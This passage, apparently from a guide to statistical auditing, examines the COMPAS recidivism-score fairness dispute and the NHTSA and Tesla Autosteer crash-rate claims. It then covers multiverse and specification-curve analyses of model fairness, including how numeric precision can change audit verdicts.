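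Chouldechova used the identity to prove that when two groups reoffend at different rates, any tool with the same predictive value for both must have different false positive rates or different false negative rates for the two groups. The only exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability, without any cut-off. They set three conditions:

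- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of, say, 30%, 30% reoffend.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

It takes only a few lines to see why these conflict. Call the average score x among people who reoffend and y among people who do not. The two balance conditions make x and y the same for both groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its reoffending rate, so

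p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so the left-hand side must be too, and the groups must reoffend at the same rate. The exception is a perfect predictor, with x = 1 and y = 0, for which the last step would divide zero by zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their theorem applies to a judge's estimates of risk as well as a computer's.

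Neither exception applied in Broward County. In ProPublica's data, the reoffending rates were different, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and COMPAS was not perfect, classifying about 65% of people correctly. An auditor can avoid the conflict by requiring fewer things to be equal, such as predictive values and only one of the error rates.

However, these base rates are rates of arrest. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, part of the difference comes from policing. Flores and colleagues acknowledged that rearrest rates reflect the behaviour of the justice system as well as defendants. Flores and colleagues, ProPublica and Northpointe all judged the score against arrests, so none of their statistics could detect bias in the arrests themselves.

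### Which errors should count

Neither proof shows which measure to prefer, and Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one, but they gave a reason to care about each. If a score of 7 means a greater risk for one group than for another, a judge has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. And if people who do not reoffend get higher scores in one group than in another, they have done nothing to deserve the difference.

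Chouldechova calculated how unequal error rates affect defendants when a higher score brings a harsher penalty. The average difference in penalty is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in the chance of being flagged. If a medium or high score added 30 days in jail, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 6.4 more days than their white counterparts. If it brought a place on a support programme instead, the same error rates would favour Black defendants. Auditors who examine only the score therefore can't establish who is harmed.

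False positive rates and calibration can both mislead. Suppose police in Broward County had arrested another 1,000 Black people for trivial offences, and that all of them got low scores and never reoffended. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45% to 29%, although nobody already in the data would have been treated better. Similarly, a tool could assign every Black defendant a 51% risk and every white defendant a 39% risk, and it would be perfectly calibrated within each group while judging people entirely by race.

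A single verdict of "biased" or "unbiased" leaves out too much. Both sides could have agreed that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher score, and that among people with higher scores, Black and white defendants reoffended at similar rates. They would still have disagreed about which finding mattered more. Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and whoever decides how a county may use the score should settle that question.

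### An error that both sides missed

Some of the dispute was about facts. For example, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had built its dataset incorrectly. The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica removed these people if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had, which left 998 reoffenders in the dataset who should not have been there.

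Barenstein found the mistake by plotting the dates on which people were scored. After April 2014, every person left in the file was a reoffender. Removing them cut the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The effect on the disputed statistics was uneven:

| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
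| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

The false positive rates did not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the error had not affected those people. The false negative rates barely changed, because the extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the others.

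ProPublica's mistake did not affect its own headline figures, but it distorted the predictive values that Northpointe preferred. With the correction, about half of the white defendants with a higher score did not reoffend. The gap in predictive values between the two groups widens from four points to six, and a two-proportion test now gives a p-value below 0.01. This weakens Northpointe's claim that a higher score meant the same for both groups at this cut-off, but it doesn't help ProPublica's case, since flagged Black defendants still reoffended more often than flagged white defendants.

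Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed the problem, although both had reanalysed the data to criticise ProPublica. Northpointe's critique did identify overlapping time intervals in another file. ProPublica admitted that error, which affected four of 10,985 defendants.

### Age, race and a secret formula

Barenstein's correction does not settle whether COMPAS gave Black defendants higher scores than white defendants with the same age and criminal record, as ProPublica's regression had suggested. That depends on how the software calculates the score, and Northpointe kept the formula secret.

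In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to work out part of the COMPAS formula from the Broward data. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the score for violent crime as a weighted sum. A higher age and a higher age at first arrest lower the score, while a history of violence, problems with work or education, and past failures to comply with supervision raise it. If that were the whole formula, the lowest scores at each age would lie on a straight line, because they would belong to people with nothing to raise their score.

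The lowest scores lay on a bent line instead. For the general reoffending score, which the guide also implied was a straight-line function of age, each extra year took off about 0.056 points up to the age of 33, 0.033 points until about 50, and 0.021 points after that. (These are points on the raw score, which Northpointe converts to the scale of 1 to 10.)

ProPublica's regression put people into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. It treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age, although COMPAS would give the younger one a higher score. Age and race are correlated in these data, so the regression could have attributed some of the effect of age to race.

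Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the COMPAS scores and tested whether race helped predict what was left. Adding race reduced the typical prediction error by only 2% to 3%. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

Rudin and colleagues' result undermines ProPublica's 45% figure but does not show that the true difference is zero, because a variable can add little to overall accuracy and still shift one group's average score. They also had no data on two groups of inputs, one on substance abuse and the other on work and education, which they expected to be highly correlated with race. They acknowledged that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their reconstruction.

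Their analysis also doesn't remove the gap in error rates. They built a model that used only age, and it was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. A tool can therefore produce unequal error rates without using race. That should reassure someone who objects only to the use of race, but not someone who objects to the unequal rates themselves.

Rudin and colleagues considered secrecy a more pressing problem than either side's definition of fairness, because outsiders could not check an individual's score. They found people with long records and very low scores. One had 22 arrests and prior charges including armed robbery, but the lowest possible score for violence. The researchers could not tell whether this was a data-entry error, a miscalculation or the correct output.

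Northpointe employees Jackson and Mendoza replied that the formula in the guide was an informal description for practitioners, and that every agency using COMPAS had full access to its variables and scoring. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues pointed out that this description was an equation, and that the agencies' access did not help the defendant. They took Northpointe's reply as a sign that the software may indeed transform age in a way the guide does not mention.

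Northpointe had a better point about criminal history. Rudin and colleagues had found surprisingly little connection between a person's record and their score, but they had counted charges, and Northpointe said that COMPAS counts arrests. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship.

Researchers and Northpointe disagreed even about how many inputs the risk score used. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) reported that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, despite collecting 137 features. Northpointe's *Official Response to Science Advances* called the figure of 137 highly misleading, because most of those features record a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. A published formula would have settled this question. By 2020, according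 to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent.

### What the published data made possible

Critics could test most of ProPublica's choices because it had released its data and code. They established that the error rates were unequal at every cut-off, that the dataset included 998 people too many, and that the regression had handled age crudely. Rudin and colleagues, among ProPublica's harshest critics, said they had found the flaws in its analysis only because of that release. Critics could not examine Northpointe's side in the same way, so the effect of race on the score remains uncertain.

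ProPublica and Flores et al. had concentrated on Black and white defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same dataset to test how COMPAS performed for Hispanic defendants.

The data also became a standard test for new methods of making algorithms fair. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) criticised researchers for using such datasets to show good performance without considering the complexities of criminal justice. Many had also used ProPublica's two-year file unaltered. Barenstein plotted the dates only after the file had been public for three years and was perhaps the most widely used in the field.

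## Did Tesla's Autosteer reduce or increase crashes?

In January 2017, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reported that Teslas had crashed less often after receiving a feature called Autosteer. It published two crash rates but not the numbers of crashes and miles used to calculate them. Outsiders therefore had much less to check than ProPublica's critics, who could start at once because ProPublica had published its data. Two years later, a company that had sued for the Tesla data reported that, among the vehicles with complete records, the crash rate had risen after they received Autosteer.

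Autosteer keeps a car in its lane. Autopilot combines it with cruise control that adjusts to traffic, and requires the driver's full attention. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after a Model S using it hit a lorry near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) closed the case without finding a defect, and reported that the rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed had "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". Dezeen reported that the rate fell from 1.3 to 0.8 crashes per million miles and that the inquiry had "vindicated" Tesla.

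Quality Control Systems (QCS), a data-analysis company in Maryland, requested the data in February 2017 and sued in June. NHTSA refused the request, saying that disclosure would harm Tesla's competitive position, but released the data in November 2018 after a court opinion went against it. QCS's report, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), found complete mileage for only 5,714 of the 43,781 vehicles. Their crash rate had risen by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles.

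### How missing miles inflated the earlier rate

NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage at which each vehicle received Autosteer. Tesla apparently supplied two odometer readings instead, the last before installation and the first after. NHTSA counted the miles up to the earlier reading as miles before Autosteer, and the miles from the later reading to the latest one on file as miles after. It ignored any miles between the two readings. If the earlier reading was missing, it counted no miles before installation.

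Three hypothetical cars illustrate the effect. Each received Autosteer at 10,000 miles and has now driven 20,000 miles in total. Each has had two crashes that deployed an airbag, one before Autosteer was installed and one after.

| Car | Last reading before | First reading after | Miles counted before | Miles counted after | Miles ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
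| B | 5,000 | 11,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| C | Missing | 11,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 11,000 |
| Total | | | 15,000 | 28,000 | 17,000 |

The true rate is one crash per 10,000 miles both before and after Autosteer is installed. NHTSA's method includes all six crashes but omits 17,000 miles, 15,000 of them from before installation. That leaves three crashes in 15,000 miles before and three in 28,000 miles after, an apparent drop of 46% in the crash rate.

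The real dataset contained thousands of vehicles like each of these:

| Mileage record | Vehicles | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (like car A) | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Gap between readings (like car B) | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| No reading before installation (like car C) | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
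| Neither installation reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| Other incomplete records | 135 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.1 |
| All vehicles | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

The bottom row reproduces NHTSA's result, a fall from 1.33 to 0.81. The negative mileage arose because NHTSA treated a missing latest reading as zero and subtracted from it. For the 14,791 vehicles with neither installation reading, NHTSA seems to have assumed that Tesla sold them with Autosteer already installed, although three of them had crashes recorded before installation.

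NHTSA therefore counted 18 of the 86 earlier crashes without any matching miles. Leaving out just those crashes would shrink the fall from 39% to 22%. The vehicles like car B drove about 59 million miles between their two readings, 2.6 times as many as NHTSA counted for them before installation. This group's crash rate rose from 0.44 to 0.71 if all those miles came before Autosteer, but fell from 1.59 to 0.37 if they all came after.

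QCS showed that the gaps were concentrated among vehicles with few counted miles before installation, so NHTSA was probably missing more mileage from before installation than from after. If the vehicles like cars B and C had each driven an average of about 1,800 uncounted miles before getting Autosteer, the earlier crash rate would have matched the later one. That is well below the roughly 7,400 miles that vehicles with complete records had each driven before installation.

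### Does the 59% rise hold up?

The vehicles with complete records seem to have been unusual, and they were not a random sample. After installation they had 1.21 crashes per million miles, while the other three large groups together had 0.67. The ignored miles do not explain the difference, because counting them would lower the rates for vehicles like cars B and C further. Perhaps the drivers, the roads, or the way Tesla's system recorded crashes differed. QCS did not know why some vehicles had exact readings and others did not.

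The counts were also small, with 32 crashes before installation and 64 after. A 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 4% rise to a 143% rise. Three fewer crashes after installation would have made the result statistically insignificant.

QCS also ran a regression that adjusted for mileage, and found that the odds of an airbag crash were 2.4 times as high after installation. This figure deserves less weight than the 59%. Without the adjustment, the odds roughly doubled, partly because the vehicles drove further after installation than before. Adjusting for the extra distance should have lowered the figure, but it raised it, because vehicles that drove further in these data were less likely to crash. QCS called this unexpected. It suggested that crashes might have lowered mileage by taking cars off the road for repairs, but acknowledged that the data might also be too inaccurate.

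Even perfect odometer readings would not have isolated Autosteer's effect. Tesla had introduced automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before Autosteer, so some of the earlier miles lacked them. The Drive cited an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety finding that these features cut frontal collisions by 40%, which could explain a fall as large as the one NHTSA reported. The features cannot explain a rise, but the absence of written-off cars could, because a car scrapped before it received Autosteer never entered the data, while a car scrapped afterwards did. Of the 86 vehicles that crashed before installation, 83 were still in use afterwards.

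QCS suggested comparing these vehicles with Teslas of the same models and years that never had Autopilot, but NHTSA had not asked Tesla for data on them. Both analyses also counted all miles driven after Autosteer was installed, including those with it switched off. They therefore estimated the effect of having Autosteer in the car, which could differ from the effect of using it.

The data therefore support neither a 40% fall nor a 59% rise in crashes as the effect of Autosteer. QCS's main conclusion was only that NHTSA's claim was "not well-founded", and it qualified its own result with "if these data are to be believed". As Claims Journal noted, it drew no conclusion about whether Autopilot was safe. But QCS went too far when it called the whole 40% reduction an artefact of missing mileage, because it also said nobody could know how much the earlier rate had been inflated.

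### The replies, and the cost of the delay

In Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit*, Tesla said QCS had "dismissed" all but 5,714 vehicles. QCS's president, Randy Whitfield, replied "We dismissed nothing" and said the report accounted for every vehicle. He was right that QCS's critique of NHTSA used the full dataset, but the 59% figure was based only on those 5,714 vehicles. Tesla added that those vehicles accounted for about 0.5% of the miles Teslas had driven by 2019, which has no bearing on whether NHTSA analysed its 2016 data correctly. NHTSA said it was reviewing the report "with interest".

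By then the 40% figure had been circulating for two years. After another fatal Autopilot crash in March 2018, Tesla cited the figure as a government finding that Autopilot reduced crashes. That May, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2018), NHTSA contradicted Tesla, calling its own analysis a "cursory comparison" and saying it had not assessed whether Autosteer was effective or even switched on.

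Careful readers could already have learned some of this from a footnote in NHTSA's report, which stated that the rates covered all miles. But they could not have discovered the missing mileage, because the published report did not mention the two odometer readings. QCS learned of them only from a letter NHTSA sent to Tesla during the lawsuit. Without the counts, nobody could calculate a margin of error. ISHN, a safety trade magazine, observed in an article on NHTSA's record in such lawsuits that most people whose requests are refused give up for lack of money or time.

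Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Claims Journal that an overworked agency had done a rough calculation that "took on greater significance than anyone intended it to". That seems a fair account of the original error, but it does not excuse withholding the data after someone asked to check it.

NHTSA later judged Autopilot much more harshly using a different method, a review of 956 individual crashes. In 211 of them, it found that a Tesla had hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla had recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to drivers. These findings do not settle whether Autosteer reduced crashes, because a system can have a dangerous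 flaw and still prevent more crashes than it causes.

### Tesla's own safety figures

Tesla has published its own crash rates since 2018. In January 2023 it revised them all, saying it had found duplicate records and crashes in which no airbag or other restraint had deployed. It also merged two categories of driving without Autopilot, one with active safety features such as automatic braking and one without. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compared the old and new versions. Up to early 2021, the two categories had averaged 48.7 and 69.7 crashes per 100 million miles. The merged category averaged 71.3, although a combined rate should fall between the two original rates. Tesla may have reclassified crashes or left out some data, but Goodall could not tell which from the published averages.

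The argument has since moved to Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable system that also handles city streets but still needs driver supervision. In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief said that a car using FSD was ten times safer. A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2026), found that Tesla had counted only crashes with airbag deployments for its own cars, but had compared them with a national average that included all crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides. He found that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot travelled about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle, not ten times.

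Benedetti did not conclude that FSD was three times safer. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 for the average US vehicle, and newer cars of every make have more safety features. Drivers also use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, and can switch it off when traffic gets difficult. Tesla dropped Autopilot from the calculation in November 2025 and reduced its claim to seven times safer, but kept the mismatched crash definitions. It did not respond to Reuters's detailed questions.

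Tesla also gave its figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, as Stan (2026) reported in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*. Its evidence for European approval, on its *Article 39* page, includes 793,000 test miles without a collision caused by FSD. This is weak evidence about serious crashes, because that distance would most likely produce none at the rate Tesla reports for North America. Tesla counted 830 major collisions there in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

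### Missing crashes and hidden reports

With 830 collisions, sampling error is only about 7% either way. Missing data are a bigger worry. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected that Tesla relies on its cars to report their own crashes. A car may send no data if the crash destroys its communications equipment. NHTSA had already found such cases, and its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) states that Tesla does not learn of all Autopilot crashes, or even all severe ones, so the true crash rate is uncertain.

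In 2017 the missing data were miles, which made driving before Autosteer look more dangerous. Missing crashes would make driving with FSD look safer. This bias would be most serious in a comparison with national figures, which come from police reports. It might largely cancel out in a comparison of Teslas with FSD on and off, if the cars failed to report crashes equally often in both cases.

The senators also objected that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. The shorter window may make only a modest difference for some kinds of crash. In NHTSA's 2024 review, 43 of 55 crashes in which drivers had accidentally overridden Autosteer happened less than five seconds after the override, so a five-second window would have included most of them.

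NHTSA's data cannot settle the question, because the order requires carmakers to report crashes but not miles. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, counted nearly 4,000 Tesla reports, about 85% of the industry's total, but acknowledged that Teslas probably also drive the most miles with driver assistance. In November 2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published on a blog critical of Tesla, used the same reports to argue that FSD was getting worse. It reported that airbag crashes away from highways had risen by 186% in a year, while Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. But the share of FSD miles driven off highways had also grown, from 36% to 42%. That shift would reduce the average distance between crashes even if FSD had become no worse on either kind of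 road.

The senators asked NHTSA to make companies disclose their mileage and the data behind their safety claims. For now, outsiders have less data than QCS eventually obtained. Tesla redacts the description of the crash in 99.9% of its reports, by Lambert's count. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that these descriptions and the software versions involved were confidential, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). Lambert has been identifying fatal crashes by matching the time, city and vehicle in each redacted report to local press stories.

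## One prediction model given thousands of fairness scores

NHTSA and QCS published different crash rates because they counted miles differently, and a reader who saw only NHTSA's figure could not tell how much it depended on that choice. An auditor can avoid this problem by publishing the results of every defensible analysis, as two sociologists did in their multiverse analysis of the red-card data. Behavioural scientists developed a variant called specification curve analysis. Other researchers have since used multiverse analysis to study the fairness of prediction models. For one prediction task, they built 61,440 models and calculated 28 fairness scores for each, about 1.7 million in all.

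### Listing the choices and crossing them

Steegen et al. (2016) demonstrated multiverse analysis on two psychology experiments about the menstrual cycle. The original researchers had reported that fertility affected women's religious and political attitudes, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. They had to decide which days of the cycle to count as fertile, because they had no direct measure of fertility, and whether a woman who ticked "dating or involved with only one partner" was single.

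Steegen et al. listed five choices of this kind and took the alternatives, where they could, from the same researchers' other papers. For the first experiment, there were five definitions of the fertile days, two ways to estimate when the next period would start, three ways to classify relationships, three rules about irregular cycles and two about women who were unsure of their dates. Any option can go with any other, so the numbers multiply:

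5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180.

Sixty of these combinations were inconsistent. Some used a woman's reported cycle length to decide whether to exclude her, but a calculated length to estimate her next period. Steegen et al. removed them and ran the original test on the remaining 120 versions of the data. The published p-value for religious attitudes was 0.012, but only seven of the 120 versions gave a significant result. In the second experiment, which had more options and more participants, 42% of the 210 versions gave a significant result.

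The percentages don't show which choices mattered, so Steegen et al. also printed a grid of p-values with the choices along its edges. For social attitudes in the second experiment, the effect was almost always significant when the women who gave the ambiguous answer counted as single, and never when they counted as being in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed that choice and cut the 210 versions to 70. Preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data, stops them from picking a favourable result but doesn't show what the other options would have given.

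Each added yes-or-no choice doubles the number of analyses, so ten choices give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Analysts who can't run them all can run a random sample.

### Testing all the results together

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) added a plot and a statistical test. The analyst removes redundant combinations as well as invalid ones, since near-copies of one analysis would only repeat its result. The plot shows the estimates from smallest to largest and marks the choices that produced each one below it.

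Simonsohn and colleagues' main example was a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. The journal that published the claim had already printed four critiques, several of which offered an analysis in which the effect disappeared. The team ran 1,728 analyses, varying which storms to drop as outliers, how to measure femininity, what to adjust for, which type of regression to use, and whether to look for an overall effect or one that grew with a storm's severity. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more for a feminine name, and only 37 were statistically significant.

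Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 were in the predicted direction. To test how often chance alone would produce results this one-sided, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times, so that any remaining link between names and deaths was accidental, and ran all 1,728 analyses on each shuffled dataset. About 16% of the shuffled datasets produced results at least as one-sided. The analyses share the same storms and deaths, so an accidental pattern in the data shifts most of the estimates in the same direction. Agreement among many analyses of one dataset is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among many datasets.

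They also tested two claims from an experiment in which researchers had sent employers fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names.

| Claim | Analyses | In the predicted direction | Significant | Shuffled datasets with at least as many significant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1,728 | 1,704 | 37 | 85% |
| Applicants with distinctively Black names get fewer callbacks | 90 | 90 | 85 | Under 0.2% |
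| A better CV helps applicants with Black names less | 90 | 79 | 13 | 16% |

Only the claim about callbacks clearly held up. The shuffling works because any CV could have carried any name. Real applicants don't receive their sex or race at random, so an auditor with an ordinary hiring log needs a different way to simulate chance results. For such cases, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which draws repeated samples from the data.

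### 61,440 models, each scored 28 ways

*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) applied multiverse analysis to fairness. Its models used US census data to predict whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. An agency with a limited budget might use such predictions to decide whom to help.

The researchers measured fairness between racial groups with the equalised odds difference. To calculate it, an auditor works out the true positive rate and false positive rate for each group, finds the widest gap between groups on each rate, and takes the larger gap. A score of 0 means the rates are the same for every group, and 1 is the worst possible score. ProPublica's figures for COMPAS would give about 0.21, the gap between the false positive rates for Black and white defendants.

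They varied nine choices in building a model and three in evaluating it:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| **Building the model** | |
| Whether to leave out race, sex or both as inputs | 4 |
| Which racial groups to drop from the training data | 5 |
| Whether to rescale numerical inputs | 2 |
| How to group ages | 4 |
| How to group incomes | 4 |
| How to turn categories into numbers | 2 |
| Type of model | 4 |
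| How to divide records between training and testing | 4 |
| Cut-off for turning a score into a decision | 3 |
| *Combinations* | *61,440* |
| **Evaluating the model** | |
| Whether to compare every racial group or only white people with everyone else | 2 |
| Whether to drop racial groups from the test data | 2 |
| Which part of the population to test on | 7 |
| *Combinations* | *28* |

Under a single evaluation method, the 61,440 models had fairness scores ranging from 0 to 1. Fairness was only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.19), so a developer could often have chosen a fairer model without losing accuracy. A model that gives everyone the same answer also scores 0, so a score of 0 is not always a good sign.

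The way developers divided records between training and testing accounted for 38% of the variation in fairness scores, though few developers would connect this choice with fairness. They can divide the records at random, or make sure that both parts contain the same proportions of insured people, of racial groups, or of both. The cut-off accounted for 8% of the variation, and the interaction between the two choices for another 31%. Nothing else reached 1%. A cut-off that singled out 10% of people produced the least fair models when the two parts were balanced by insurance status, but the fairest models on average with any other split. An auditor who varied one choice at a time would have missed this. Running every combination was unnecessary, though, because random samples of 1% of them were enough to identify nearly the same important choices.

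The 28 evaluations are more troubling for audits because they don't change the model or its predictions. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model whose scores varied by a typical amount got 0.638 when Simson and colleagues compared every racial group on the full test data, and a perfect 0 under other evaluations.

A vendor could exploit this to make a finished model look fair. Suppose the model correctly identifies 60% of insured white people, 90% of insured people in a second racial group, and 30% in a third group the same size as the second. The widest gap is 60 percentage points. If the vendor merges the two smaller groups into one "minority" group, the merged rate is 60% and the gap disappears. The vendor could also drop the smallest groups on grounds of privacy, or test the model only in San Francisco because that data was easiest to get.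 Each decision has an innocent explanation, and the published score would be calculated correctly.

Simson and colleagues call this "fairness hacking". They also use the term for a simpler trick that other researchers had described: calculating several fairness measures and reporting only the most flattering. Fairness measures can conflict, as they did for COMPAS, so a vendor with a biased tool may well find one that makes it look fair.

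Some of the spread probably comes from sampling error. The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the training data. If a group has one insured person in the test data, its true positive rate is either 0 or 1, so that one person can produce a very large gap in a comparison of every pair of groups. An honest auditor would have a statistical reason to leave such a group out. But the score would not measure how the model treats that group's members, and the auditor should tell readers so.

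### When the options are not equally good

Simson and colleagues did not consider all 28 evaluations good practice. They strongly discouraged dropping racial groups, but included the option because machine-learning researchers do it. This exposes a weakness in the method. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) objected that multiverse analysis treats the alternatives as arbitrary or equally reasonable, with little guidance on how to judge whether they are. If some options are worse than others, combining them all can produce many wrong answers that obscure the right one.

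Each choice that includes a bad option shrinks the share of sound analyses. If an auditor faces three choices with two good options each, there are eight possible analyses, all sound. Adding one bad option to each choice raises the total to 27, of which only 30% are sound. With nine such choices, the number in Simson and colleagues' models, the share would be under 3%, so the sound analyses could look like outliers even if they all agreed.

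Del Giudice and Gangestad describe three ways options can fail to be equivalent. One option may measure the quantity of interest better than another. Two options may estimate different effects, as when some red-card teams adjusted for a player's position and others did not. Or one may be less precise and so more likely to miss a real effect. They advise analysts to sort their choices by whether there are good reasons to treat the options as equivalent, good reasons not to, or it is unclear. They would still run a multiverse analysis in the unclear cases, but as an exploration.

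The invented hiring file shows the problem on a small scale. An auditor could keep or drop the five incomplete forms and apply either the four-fifths rule or Cole's significance test, which makes four possible analyses. Only Ames's, which keeps all the forms and applies the four-fifths rule, counts against the tool. (Dropping the forms and running the test gives a p-value of 0.14.) The auditor could truthfully report that three of the four analyses showed no problem. But two of those three are significance tests that could detect only a large gap in a sample this small, and the third depends on dropping forms that may be incomplete because of the tool.

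The inventors of both methods had anticipated part of the objection. Steegen et al. accepted that some options might be better than others, and expected readers to use what they knew about the options when reading the grid. In the second experiment, one definition of the fertile days gave almost no significant effects on religious attitudes, while another gave mostly significant ones. A reader with good reason to prefer one definition could look at only that part of the grid. Steegen et al. still wanted analysts to include every plausible option unless one was clearly the best.

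Simonsohn and colleagues recommend that analysts include only the analyses they consider valid. Experts will disagree about which analyses are valid, and a specification curve can't settle that. It can show whether two experts reached different conclusions because they accept different analyses or because each reported a few favourable ones from similar sets. Analysts need a reason to exclude an option, though. In *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, Short et al. (2026) observe that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory. If so, many choices will belong in Del Giudice and Gangestad's uncertain category.

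The objection is a good reason to distrust headlines like "80% of analyses found no bias", because the percentage depends on which options the auditor listed. It is a much weaker objection to the grid itself. Auditors may also have an advantage over psychologists, because how an organisation uses a system can rule out some options. If an agency will use a model across a whole state, a test in one city is a poor substitute for a test on the state's population, whatever theory of fairness the auditor holds.

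### The same model run with different arithmetic

Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, varied how a computer carries out a model's arithmetic, which most auditors would not think of as a choice. A model computes a score by adding up many products, and the computer rounds them to a limited number of digits. Different chips and software round differently or add in a different order, so the same model can give the same person very slightly different scores. The decision changes only if the person's score is so close to the threshold that the rounding moves it across.

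In November 2026 Zhang and Chu reported how often this changes an audit's verdict. They kept the model, records, threshold and audit code fixed. The models included several small conventional ones and two language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They predicted income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission.

Changing only the arithmetic had little effect. Standard 32-bit calculation gave the same result as a more precise 64-bit reference for all 204,204 of the smaller language model's decisions. A faster, less precise setting called TF32 changed 41 decisions on one type of chip and 39 on another. Only about 22 of these were the same on both, so whose decision changed depended partly on the chip. But none of the 312 verdicts changed under the tests that Zhang and Chu had specified in advance, which did not weight the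 records. When they weighted the census records to represent the population, one verdict changed, because TF32 moved the gap from 0.04999, just inside their limit of 0.05, to 0.0501 on one chip and 0.0503 on the other.

The lower-precision formats that companies often use to save money when running language models had larger effects. The clearest case was the 24-billion-parameter model's employment predictions for 20,000 people. Zhang and Chu calculated the demographic-parity gap, the difference between the shares of men and women the model selected, and the equalised-odds gap. The model passed if a gap was no more than 0.05, a limit they chose for diagnosis, with no legal standing.

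| How the model ran | Share selected | Demographic-parity gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit reference | 44.7% | 0.0567 | 0.0515 |
| 16-bit, in commonly used serving software | 46.1% | 0.0516 | 0.0464 |
| 8-bit, in the same software | 54.4% | 0.0417 | 0.0394 |
| 8-bit, with the threshold moved to select as many people as the reference | 44.7% | 0.0541 | 0.0481 |

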